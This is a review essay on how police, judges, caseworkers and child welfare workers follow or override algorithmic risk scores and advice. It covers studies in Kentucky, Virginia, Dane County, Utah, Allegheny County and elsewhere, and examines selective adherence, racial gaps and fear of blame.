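Selten and colleagues draw two conclusions with opposite implications. The first is that officers who weigh a recommendation against what they know can stop a faulty one. For example, if the software sends a patrol to a quiet farm road after a robbery beside the highway, an experienced officer will probably notice the mistake.

But the same officer is unlikely to catch errors he shares with the software, and he may also reject sound advice. Suppose developers have removed a bias from their software, but the officer still has it. The corrected recommendations will conflict with his judgment exactly where it is biased, so he will be least inclined to trust them there. Selten and colleagues therefore argue that public bodies can't rely on individual officials to judge the quality of these systems and need organizational safeguards too.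 They mention a case study of predictive policing in which Dutch officers treated the software as a "helping hand", while German officers had less freedom to depart from its recommendations.

Both conclusions are inferences from a difference in trust. The vignettes had no correct answer, so the study could not show whether officers stop faulty recommendations or reject sound ones. An experiment would need to include both correct and incorrect advice to show this.

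### Right and wrong advice at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They gave a first answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Kahn and colleagues randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

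Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages are of all easier rounds, including those in which the algorithm was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

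Kahn and colleagues cautiously attribute this difference to the cadets' training, which includes the use of AI. But the two groups also differed in other ways. The public was surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the public. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing, which gave them good reason to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI, but they couldn't adjust for the three years between the surveys.

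Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, 44.4 and 45.1 percent of the time, and they call this algorithm aversion. Both figures are probably much too high, because the researchers counted participants as following the advice only if they switched their answer. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept his answer therefore appears to count as having rejected it. The 44.4 percent represents 229 of 516 rounds. Since the advice was correct in only about half of the 516 rounds, cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe of people whose initial answers were usually right.

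Kahn and colleagues' experiment tests the effects of an adviser's source and stated reliability, not whether people prefer advice that agrees with them. They recorded each person's first answer, so they knew whether the advice agreed with it, but they measured switching, and advice that confirms an answer gives nobody a reason to switch. The source made almost no difference to the cadets, who switched 6.5 percent of the time with the algorithm and 6.1 percent with the analyst. Stated reliability made more difference to them. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. Stated reliability made hardly any difference to the public.

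### Police, lawyers and the source of advice

In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) also varied the source. Their three survey experiments had 1,019 American participants with experience in the field, mostly lawyers, paralegals and police, with a few judges.

In the first, participants read profiles of real defendants from Florida and estimated each one's chance of committing another felony within two years. They then saw another forecast and could revise their own. Kennedy and colleagues attributed the same forecast to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like the participant. They measured its influence as the weight of advice, where *u*₁ is the first estimate, *u*₂ the final one and *a* the advice:

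weight = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*a* − *u*₁|

A lawyer who starts at 40 percent, sees advice of 60 percent and ends at 45 percent has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. The weight was below 0.5 in 79 percent of cases, so participants mostly stayed closer to their own initial view than to the advice, regardless of its source. They gave the algorithm about 6 percentage points more weight than the judge (p < .01), and gave the judge about 12 percentage points more than the survey (p < .001).

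In the second experiment, participants decided whether to issue a search warrant after a robbery suspect was identified with 75 percent certainty. Support for the warrant was about 5 percentage points higher when the identification came from facial recognition software or an eyewitness than when it came from an anonymous informant. The third experiment concerned a cocaine conspiracy for which state guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years in prison, but an adviser recommended two years. Participants stayed closer to the recommendation when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor than when it came from an algorithm or a judge. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that a call for leniency may be more persuasive from a prosecutor, because prosecutors normally want harsher sentences.

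None of these experiments varied how closely the advice matched participants' own judgment. Participants in the second and third gave no opinion before they saw the advice, so the two can't be compared. The first could be extended to test whether a match matters, because the distance between *a* and *u*₁ measures how far the advice was from the participant's own estimate. If people discount advice that contradicts them, the weight they give it should fall as that distance grows.

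Kennedy and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the adviser and compared their answers with what they had done. One said he didn't trust the algorithm because he had no idea what it was calculating, yet gave it slightly more weight than other advice. Another wrote that algorithms are good and gave the forecast no weight. If stated trust is such a poor guide to behavior among American lawyers and police, the small difference in stated trust among Dutch officers in the police experiment is weak evidence about their decisions.

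*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts received their lists of cases from either a manager or an algorithm. Replacing the managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. This experiment also tests the effect of the source, and the lists were work assignments rather than advice that analysts could weigh against their own view of a case.

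### Tests that start from the official's own opinion

Researchers have tested congruence more directly in health care. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI system's triage recommendations more when these agreed with expert judgment. In *When two wrongs don't make a right*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples. Their answers were closer to the software's advice when it mirrored their flawed estimates, though time pressure seemed to weaken this link. These results are consistent with the police experiment, and acceptance is closer to a decision than trust is. But agreement between an expert's decision and the advice doesn't by itself show that the advice influenced the decision.

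A Danish experiment fits the pattern less well. Petersen's *Decision-Support Systems at the Frontline* surveyed 772 caseworkers in 39 unemployment agencies and found that software predictions changed both their assessments of clients and their behavior towards them. In most cases the predictions also made caseworkers less certain of their assessments, even when the two agreed. Confirmation bias would normally be expected to make them more certain when that happened. Perhaps seeing any prediction reminds caseworkers that they could be wrong.

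The most informative test was a field experiment in employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014, with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers. Arni and Körtner (2026) analyze it in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*. After the first meeting, each caseworker recorded how long she expected the person to be unemployed. Software also predicted this, and she saw its prediction for a randomly chosen half of her cases. Arni and Körtner could therefore compare cases in which the caseworker's own estimate was the same but she saw the software's prediction in only some of them.

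The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment. Instead, when the software predicted a short spell of unemployment, caseworkers became more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell, which looks like selective adherence.

Arni and Körtner explain it differently. Supervisors in these offices monitor how quickly people find work. Without a prediction, a caseworker can blame a long spell of unemployment on a difficult case. Once the software has labelled the case easy, a long spell looks like her fault, so she works harder to avoid one. The extra effort is most worthwhile when she also thinks the person can find work quickly, because the target is then achievable. Confirmation alone doesn't explain why the effect weakened as the predicted spell grew longer, because a caseworker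 who expected a long spell should have been just as ready to act on a prediction that agreed with her.

The caseworkers also had good reason not to rely on this software. Its predictions explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3 percent. Their beliefs seemed to change only modestly in response to the software, but Arni and Körtner measured this with a second survey about three months later, which caseworkers completed for 37 percent of cases.

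A further experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by hiding the predictions from supervisors and telling caseworkers so. The extra meetings should disappear if caseworkers were protecting their reputations, but continue if they were responding to predictions that matched their own judgment.

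## What happens when judges see risk scores?

Judges often override risk scores, and seeing a score changes only a modest share of their decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, nearly all of it American, reaches the same conclusion. Judges' responses to scores vary widely, but the variation is more clearly linked to the judge, the court and the charge than to the defendant's race.

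### How a score reaches a judge

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant may go home before trial and on what terms. The judge can accept a promise to return to court, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require money bail or order detention. A pretrial risk score predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. A sentencing risk score predicts whether a convicted person will offend again.

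*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how judges in Kentucky received risk assessments from 2011 to 2013. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant in jail, filled in a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had missed court before, and added up the points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the points behind it, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

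Other courts use different procedures. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers four Utah counties where judges made the first decision alone from an electronic file, with no hearing. Besides the score, they had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. In a large mid-Atlantic city, judges received a report with two scores, each from 1 to 6, and a recommendation. Pretrial officers there advised judges to depart from the algorithm in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always to urge detention, so some judges had two conflicting recommendations.

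Someone has to decide which risk scores should lead to release, and that choice is political. Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for every defendant rated low or moderate risk, which covered 90 percent of cases. Judges had previously granted such release in 32 percent. A judge who overrode the recommendation might therefore have accepted the prediction but wanted a stricter policy.

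Judges can usually override risk scores easily. Kentucky judges only had to give a reason, and "flight risk" was enough. Green notes that the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores at sentencing on the understanding that judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them.

Some of the selection happens before the judge sees the score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites research in which court staff adjusted the inputs until the score matched their own view of the defendant. A judge who then followed the score would appear to be taking the algorithm's advice but would actually be following the staff's view.

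### Kentucky's fading reform

Kentucky's recommendation took effect in June 2011 as part of House Bill 463, which also required judges to consider the risk level. Megan Stevenson tracked the state's bail decisions before and after the change in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the first months, the share of people who could leave jail without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020).

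A rise in release without bail doesn't mean an equal rise in the number of people leaving jail, because some defendants would have paid money bail and gone home anyway. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the reform had little or no effect on incarceration, even though the tool recommended less of it for a large share of defendants.

More than half of the early gain had disappeared by 2016, according to a magazine summary, Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*. Esthappan, summarizing Stevenson's study, links the decline to waning support for the tool among court administrators. Kentucky also stopped using that version of the checklist in mid-2013, and the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have left judges with a more serious mix of cases.

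A judge who gradually returns to her old habits will follow lenient recommendations mainly where she would have been lenient anyway. An observer could not distinguish this from ignoring the score. She is adhering selectively, based on her prior opinion about how strict bail should be, and this can happen without any reference to race.

Albright isolated the effect of the recommendation more carefully, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 and leaving out the offences affected by the change in policing. High-risk defendants received no recommendation, so they show what would have happened without one:

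effect = (change for low- and moderate-risk cases) − (change for high-risk cases)

By this measure, release without money bail ("lenient bail") rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent. Part of the rise may have come from judges who had not previously asked for the risk level, though Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, from a base of 16 percent, for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. So judges do respond to recommendations, even though they override most of them.

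### Did Kentucky judges ignore lenient advice for Black defendants?

Judges as a group overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. An earlier version of Albright (2024) estimated that, among defendants with the same risk score, the recommendation raised lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Judges had treated Black and white defendants with the same score about equally before the reform, and the gap appeared only where the recommendation applied. The Dutch teacher-dismissal experiments had no such baseline from before the advice was introduced.

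Albright then tested whether individual judges treated their own Black and white defendants differently. When the analysis allowed judges to differ in how they responded to the recommendation, the gap shrank from 8 points to about 2 and was no longer statistically significant, which means that most of the original gap came from differences between judges.

A racial gap can arise this way even if no judge treats defendants differently because of race. Suppose a rural judge hears 1,000 cases, 50 of them with Black defendants, and the recommendation leads her to grant lenient bail in 20 more cases per hundred, whatever the defendant's race. A city judge also hears 1,000 cases, 400 of them with Black defendants, and grants it in only five more per hundred, also regardless of race. Together they grant lenient bail to 220 more of their 1,550 white defendants, a rise of 14.2 percentage points, and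 to 30 more of their 450 Black defendants, a rise of 6.7 points.

Kentucky resembles this example. Black people make up less than 5 percent of defendants in over half of its counties and more than 30 percent in a handful. Albright found that judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation about 4 points less. The relationship was about as large after accounting for judges' experience, elections and local crime, but it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included whether the county was rural. City courts may have been less responsive for reasons unrelated to race. Judges may also be stricter in places with more Black defendants because of who lives there, in which case race still matters, but at the level of the court.

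Stevenson had found much the same. Once she accounted for courts changing in different ways after the reform, she no longer found a change in racial disparities.

Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), citing an earlier version of Albright's work, reports that judges ignored lenient recommendations for Black defendants more often than for similar white ones. That is true of Kentucky's judges taken together, but readers could easily assume it describes each judge. Albright's 2025 version leaves the racial analysis out of its main text, so the 2024 estimates remain the most recent. They are good evidence of selective adherence by judge or by place, but the evidence for selective adherence by race is weak because the remaining gap of 2 points within judges, though it could be real, can't be distinguished from zero with these data.

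### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a sentencing risk score in 2003 to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges used it. The American Constitution Society brief found that the score had as little effect on incarceration as in Kentucky, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the score's influence declined over time, as it had in Kentucky.

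Judges departed from the score in consistent ways, most clearly with young defendants. Following the score strictly would have lengthened their sentences, and judges' departures prevented some of that increase. This is selective adherence by type of case, but it is hard to call a mistake. A sentence is supposed to reflect blame and deterrence as well as risk, so a judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a shorter sentence.

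The law gives judges no reason to consider race, but Stevenson and Doleac found that Black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same score. This result is troubling, but it doesn't by itself show that judges used the score selectively, because they might have sentenced Black defendants just as harshly without seeing a score. Defendants with the same score may also have committed offences of different gravity, since the comparison controls only for what the score contains.

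In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as tentative, following every recommendation led to shorter sentences and less incarceration, but slightly more reoffending.

### Which judges do better than the algorithm?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether judges' overrides improve decisions. They compared bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city with the algorithm that advised them. A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one even if she is bad at choosing whom to release, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

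Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the same release rate)

Here *M* is the misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest scores, and 12 of those would have committed misconduct. Her rate is 17.5 percent and the algorithm's is 15 percent, so Δ*M* is 2.5 percentage points. A positive number means that her overrides made decisions less accurate. Because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, Angelova and colleagues estimated the algorithm's rate using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges.

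On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 and 10 percent shares in the abstract of the journal version.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and records, so their adherence rates didn't distinguish them. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The bad judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little about misconduct, and too little to aggravating factors noted by pretrial officers, which are much more predictive. They also became more likely to detain people with low scores after a different defendant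 on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

Selective adherence here varies mainly by judge, though race may play some part. In a survey, the weaker judges reported giving far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money. The weaker judges also overreacted to violent news most when defendants resembled the typical person arrested for a violent crime, which looks a lot like stereotyping. But judges' overrides performed about equally badly for defendants of different races, so bias against one group can't account for the whole problem.

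The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but this finding calls for caution. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the study covered 62 judges, so the best 10 percent is about six people.

### Two randomized trials

The most direct way to learn how a risk score affects judges' decisions is to show it to them in some cases and hide it in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presented the first trial of this kind, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Over 30 months from 2017 to 2019, the court calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case, but the judge saw it only in randomly chosen cases. The PSA uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

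*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Imai and colleagues have since reported a second trial with the same tool, covering 9,855 first arrests in Utah. The table, calculated from the published counts and percentages, shows how often judges disagreed with the recommendation. "Released" means the judge required no cash bail.

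| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: PSA favored release, judge set cash bail | 15% | 11% |
| Dane County: PSA favored cash bail, judge released | 57% | 48% |
| Utah: PSA favored release, judge set cash bail | 80% | 72% |
| Utah: PSA favored stricter terms, judge released | 15% | 16% |

Dane County judges who saw the score agreed with it in 75.5 percent of cases, which looks like a high adherence rate. But judges who never saw it agreed with it in 69.9 percent. Seeing the score therefore brought about six more decisions per hundred into line with it. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 percent as the rate at which judges followed the PSA when they had it, but that figure belongs to the group without it.)

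The score barely changed the overall use of cash bail in Dane County, which was 25.2 percent without the score and 25.6 percent with it. Judges moved slightly towards the PSA's recommendations, but some of these were harsher and others milder, so the changes cancelled out. A public body that looked only at its total number of bail orders would conclude that judges had ignored the tool.

Seeing the PSA risk score didn't make judges' decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge set cash bail for someone who would have behaved, or released someone who went on to misbehave. The error rate was about the same with and without the score, and it didn't improve significantly for white, non-white, male or female defendants. On its own, the PSA was less accurate than the judges for missed court dates and violent crimes.

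This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that an algorithm outperformed most judges, but the two studies used different tools in different places and measured different things. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent of Dane County cases, compared with the judges' 25 percent. Since most defendants would have behaved if released, a stricter rule leads to unnecessary bail more often. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences in strictness by comparing the judges and the algorithm at the same release rate.

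The Utah judges were far stricter than the tool, whereas the Dane County judges had been more lenient than it. The Utah judges set cash bail for four out of five defendants the PSA would have released when they could not see its recommendation, and for a little under three out of four when they could. Seeing the recommendation raised the share of all defendants who owed no cash bail from about 18 to 24 percent. In both places judges moved towards the advice but stayed much closer to where they had started, as the lawyers and police did in Kennedy and colleagues' experiments. Judges in different courts can therefore override the same score in opposite directions, mostly towards leniency in one and mostly towards harshness in another.

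The Dane County data are too imprecise to tell us much about whether judges followed the score more for one race. The effect of the score on agreement was 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. If we split the cases into two roughly equal groups, white and non-white, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is about 4.0, so the margin of error is around 8 points either way. A gap as large as the one in Kentucky could easily have gone unnoticed.

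Risk scores may affect judges' decisions differently for women and men. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), showing judges the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women and barely affected decisions for men. This might be bias in favor of women, but it might also be reasonable, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that tools which ignore gender overstate women's risk of reoffending.

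Trials like these may understate a score's effect, because a judge who sees the PSA in half of her cases can learn roughly which defendants get favorable scores and apply that knowledge to the other half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulated judges based on the Dane County data to explore how judges' biases can change the measured effect of a score.

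### What laboratory studies found

Green and Chen's experiments provide the clearest evidence of selective adherence by race. They asked lay participants to predict defendants' risk, some with an algorithm's score and some without. Participants who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. They also followed high scores more when the defendant was Black and low scores more when the defendant was white. Prejudice that participants would have shown without the score can't fully explain this difference, because the experiments compared them with a group that didn't see it.

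It's less clear that judges would behave the same way. Participants in such experiments see only a few facts about each defendant, so race may stand out more than it does in a file full of police reports. They also have no legal training and face no consequences for being wrong. Training might reduce the effect and fear of consequences might increase it, but no laboratory study with judges settles which matters more.

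Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. As with the West Point cadets, this figure understates agreement because it leaves out cases where the first prediction already matched the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report no racial comparison from this study.

Field research gives less support to a general racial effect. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles on risk assessment and found little evidence of unequal effects by race or ethnicity, though they judged few of the studies to be of good quality. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) reviewed 22 observational studies of risk tools and found that incarceration fell on average (odds ratio 0.63), but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

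### Fear of blame

A judge might ignore a low risk score even if she believes it, because newspapers will report her decision if she releases someone who then hurts somebody. Nobody will know if she detains someone who would have behaved, so detention is safer for her.

Albright models this as a comparison of costs. In slightly simplified form, the judge sets money bail when

*P*ₘ × *C*ₘ > *P*_d × *C*_d

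where *P*ₘ is the chance of misconduct after lenient bail, *C*ₘ is the blame the judge would suffer for it, *P*_d is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *C*_d is what detaining someone costs the judge. Suppose *P*ₘ is 0.2, *C*ₘ is 10, *P*_d is 0.5 and *C*_d is 3. The left side is 2.0 and the right side is 1.5, so she sets money bail. Now the legislature recommends leniency, which lets her share the blame if things go wrong. If *C*ₘ falls to 7, the left side falls to 1.4 and she releases the defendant. Her view of his risk hasn't changed at all.

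Albright looked for this effect among people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, so they learned nothing new from the recommendation. The rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. That fits the theory, but judges might also have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or have found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it.

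Elections are a better test of whether blame affects judges' decisions, because they change how much blame a judge faces without changing the defendants or the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that bail judges seeking re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra adherence did little for public safety.

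Judges gave similar accounts when Esthappan interviewed 27 of them in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023. Judges in one county said they tried to avoid decisions that could put them in the local paper the next day. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Hall, admitted that he sometimes cites the score to justify a decision that a victim opposes. When a score was inconvenient, judges announced that they were ruling "despite" it and gave their own assessment of the case. Esthappan argues that judges face political consequences when they release someone against a score and the person is arrested again, but not when they are harsher than the score.

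Departing from a score to avoid blame differs from selective adherence in the strict sense. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant the week before an election may agree with the score completely, but her decisions will look like those of a judge who trusts only high scores. Fear of blame could even produce a racial gap without any difference in what judges believe about individual defendants. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may expect a recommendation to give them less protection from political criticism, and so follow it less.

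However, fear of blame can't fully explain how judges decide. Dane County judges released about half of the people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, even when they saw the recommendation. A judge worried about bad press would avoid those releases.

### What the score leaves out

Many overrides depend on the charge. Esthappan watched a judge he calls Garcia detain a man with a low score because the man had carried a gun with an extended magazine. She told the court that the charge outweighed the score, which did not account for weapons. In her interview, she described an opposite case, in which a 62-year-old with a high score was arrested with a tenth of a gram of crack. She rejected the recommended restrictions because the score reflected a long and mostly irrelevant criminal history.

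Judges can give the current charge too much weight, although both overrides sound sensible and a score that omits weapons surely misses something. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose study of bail decisions Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, found that judges tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. In Angelova and colleagues' study, however, the best judges were less likely than the others to release people accused of violence against an adult. Apparently, considering the charge helps up to a point, but most judges give it too much weight.

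The Utah trial hints that judges have useful information that the score leaves out. In cases where the judge didn't see the score, researchers could look at the defendants whom the PSA would have recommended releasing. Of these, 9.8 percent of those the judge released were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0 percent of those given cash bail. The judges may have identified the riskier people, or they may only have noticed differences in criminal record that a simple release recommendation conceals. Bail itself may also have affected who was arrested again. Imai and colleagues warn that these raw rates can't show whether the judges' decisions were correct.

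## What happens when child welfare workers see risk scores?

Child welfare workers treat a risk score as one piece of information among several and often decide against it. This selective use seems to help children in some counties but not others. In one Colorado county, children had fewer injuries when workers could see the score, while in another the score rarely changed a decision.

### The screening decision

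American child protection agencies respond to about four million calls a year alleging abuse or neglect, according to *Better Together?*, a paper on a field experiment by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills. Each call becomes a referral, which may name several children. Staff then either screen the referral in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. They have minutes to decide, and agencies can't visit every family. Staff may leave a child with an abuser if they wrongly screen out a referral, but an unnecessary investigation can itself be traumatic.

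The tools in these studies give each child a score from 1 to 20 based on the predicted chance of removal from home within two years. Each score covers about a twentieth of children, ranked by risk, so it shows a child's rank, not the size of the risk. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5 percent, 15 meant 14 percent and 20 meant 48 percent. A worker who read 15 out of 20 as a 75 percent chance would overestimate the risk more than fivefold.

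The score summarizes the family's record with public agencies and leaves out the new allegation. A child with no record may therefore get a low score even when the caller describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Another child may get a high score because of old reports, even though the new report describes nothing the law counts as abuse. A worker who departs from the score in either case may still accept the prediction.

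The score usually comes without a recommendation, so researchers have to decide how high a score must be to count as advice to investigate before they can calculate an adherence rate.

### When the software showed the wrong score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its screening tool in August 2016. One model predicted removal from home and another predicted a further referral. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the referral. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool also showed a "mandatory" flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen the referral out.

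A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong. Database queries returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the software most often understated the risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced. Most were close, but some differed by many points. This accident is valuable because no agency could ethically show workers wrong scores on purpose.

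Workers overrode the mandatory flag, screening the case out, in 34 percent of all flagged cases and 43 percent of those flagged by mistake. They also noticed danger that the score understated. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. After investigation, the agency offered services in more than half of the understated cases and 15 percent of the others.

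Workers could do this because they had the caller's account and could still look up the family's correct history in the county's records. The fault affected only the figures that went into the score. Many workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool didn't explain its scores or show its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records.

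But the workers didn't know that any scores were wrong. A worker who ignored every score and read only the file would also appear to be correcting the errors. The main evidence that workers used the tool is that they screened in 58 percent of the cases that would have deserved a mandatory flag before it was introduced and 71 percent afterwards, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45 percent. They seem to have given the score some weight, but less than they gave the file.

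A 2022 follow-up by the same researchers, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), accounted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, and found that the fault had not affected referrals at random. Among referrals with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. If workers had only been correcting the error, the odds would have been equal. The agency was also more likely to offer these families services or reopen an earlier case. They apparently had problems that even the correct score missed, so part of what looked like skill at spotting wrong scores was a response to unusually serious cases.

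The follow-up also found a hint of automation bias. The odds that workers screened in a referral were about 2.4 times as high when it had a false mandatory flag as when a comparable referral had no flag, and investigations of the falsely flagged referrals were less likely to lead to services. Only 41 referrals had a false flag, and the result (p = .02) missed the threshold of .01 that Fogliato and colleagues had set. This result is compatible with the earlier finding that workers overrode false flags more often than flags in general. Workers may have seen that many of these cases were less serious, but still investigated more of them than they would have without the flag. Needing a supervisor's approval to override a flag could produce this effect even in a worker who doesn't believe the score.

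These overrides are corrective in a limited sense. The researchers know that the software miscalculated the score, but a miscalculated score can still lead to the right decision about a child.

### Did workers correct the algorithm's racial gap?

Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that Allegheny workers followed high scores more readily when a child was Black. If workers had done so, the tool's introduction should have raised investigations of high-scoring Black children the most. The estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Workers screened in referrals involving a Black child more often than others, but the gap was 9 percentage points both before and after the tool's introduction.

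Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the county had let the algorithm decide alone. Using corrected scores, they assumed it would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more. The table covers August 2016 to May 2018 and shows how workers' disagreements with this rule changed the share of children screened in.

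| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone would screen in | 71.0% | 50.9% |
| Algorithm in, workers out | −22.3 points | −17.6 points |
| Algorithm out, workers in | +13.1 points | +19.5 points |
| Workers with the tool screened in | 61.8% | 52.8% |

(The paper gives 29.5 percent for white children in the third row, but its own counts imply 19.5.)

The algorithm's gap of 20 points shrank to 9 in the workers' decisions. Cheng and colleagues credit the workers' discretion, but disagreement will shrink a gap even if it is completely random. Suppose that workers reverse a share *f* of the algorithm's decisions by rolling dice, at the same rate for both groups. Then

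new gap = (1 − 2*f*) × old gap

Allegheny workers disagreed with the algorithm in about 36 percent of cases. Reversing its recommendations at random at that rate would have cut the gap from 20 points to about 6, while the workers cut it to 9. So the smaller gap doesn't by itself show that workers identified the cases where the algorithm was unfair.

It also doesn't show that the tool made workers fairer. Their gap was already 11.3 points before the tool arrived, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that workers may have kept making decisions much as they had before. A smaller gap could even be a worse result if it meant that children in real danger went without a visit.

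Interviews offer better evidence of what workers were thinking. In July 2021, the researchers observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Many said the tool scored families too high if they had relied on public services, because families with private therapists leave no such record. One caseworker wanted to screen out a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing. Some said they considered race only to allow for prejudice in the people who report families, while others said they didn't look at race at all. But the researchers had shown them figures on the racial gap before asking about it, and the decisions were at least three years old, so workers may have given tidier reasons than they had at the time.

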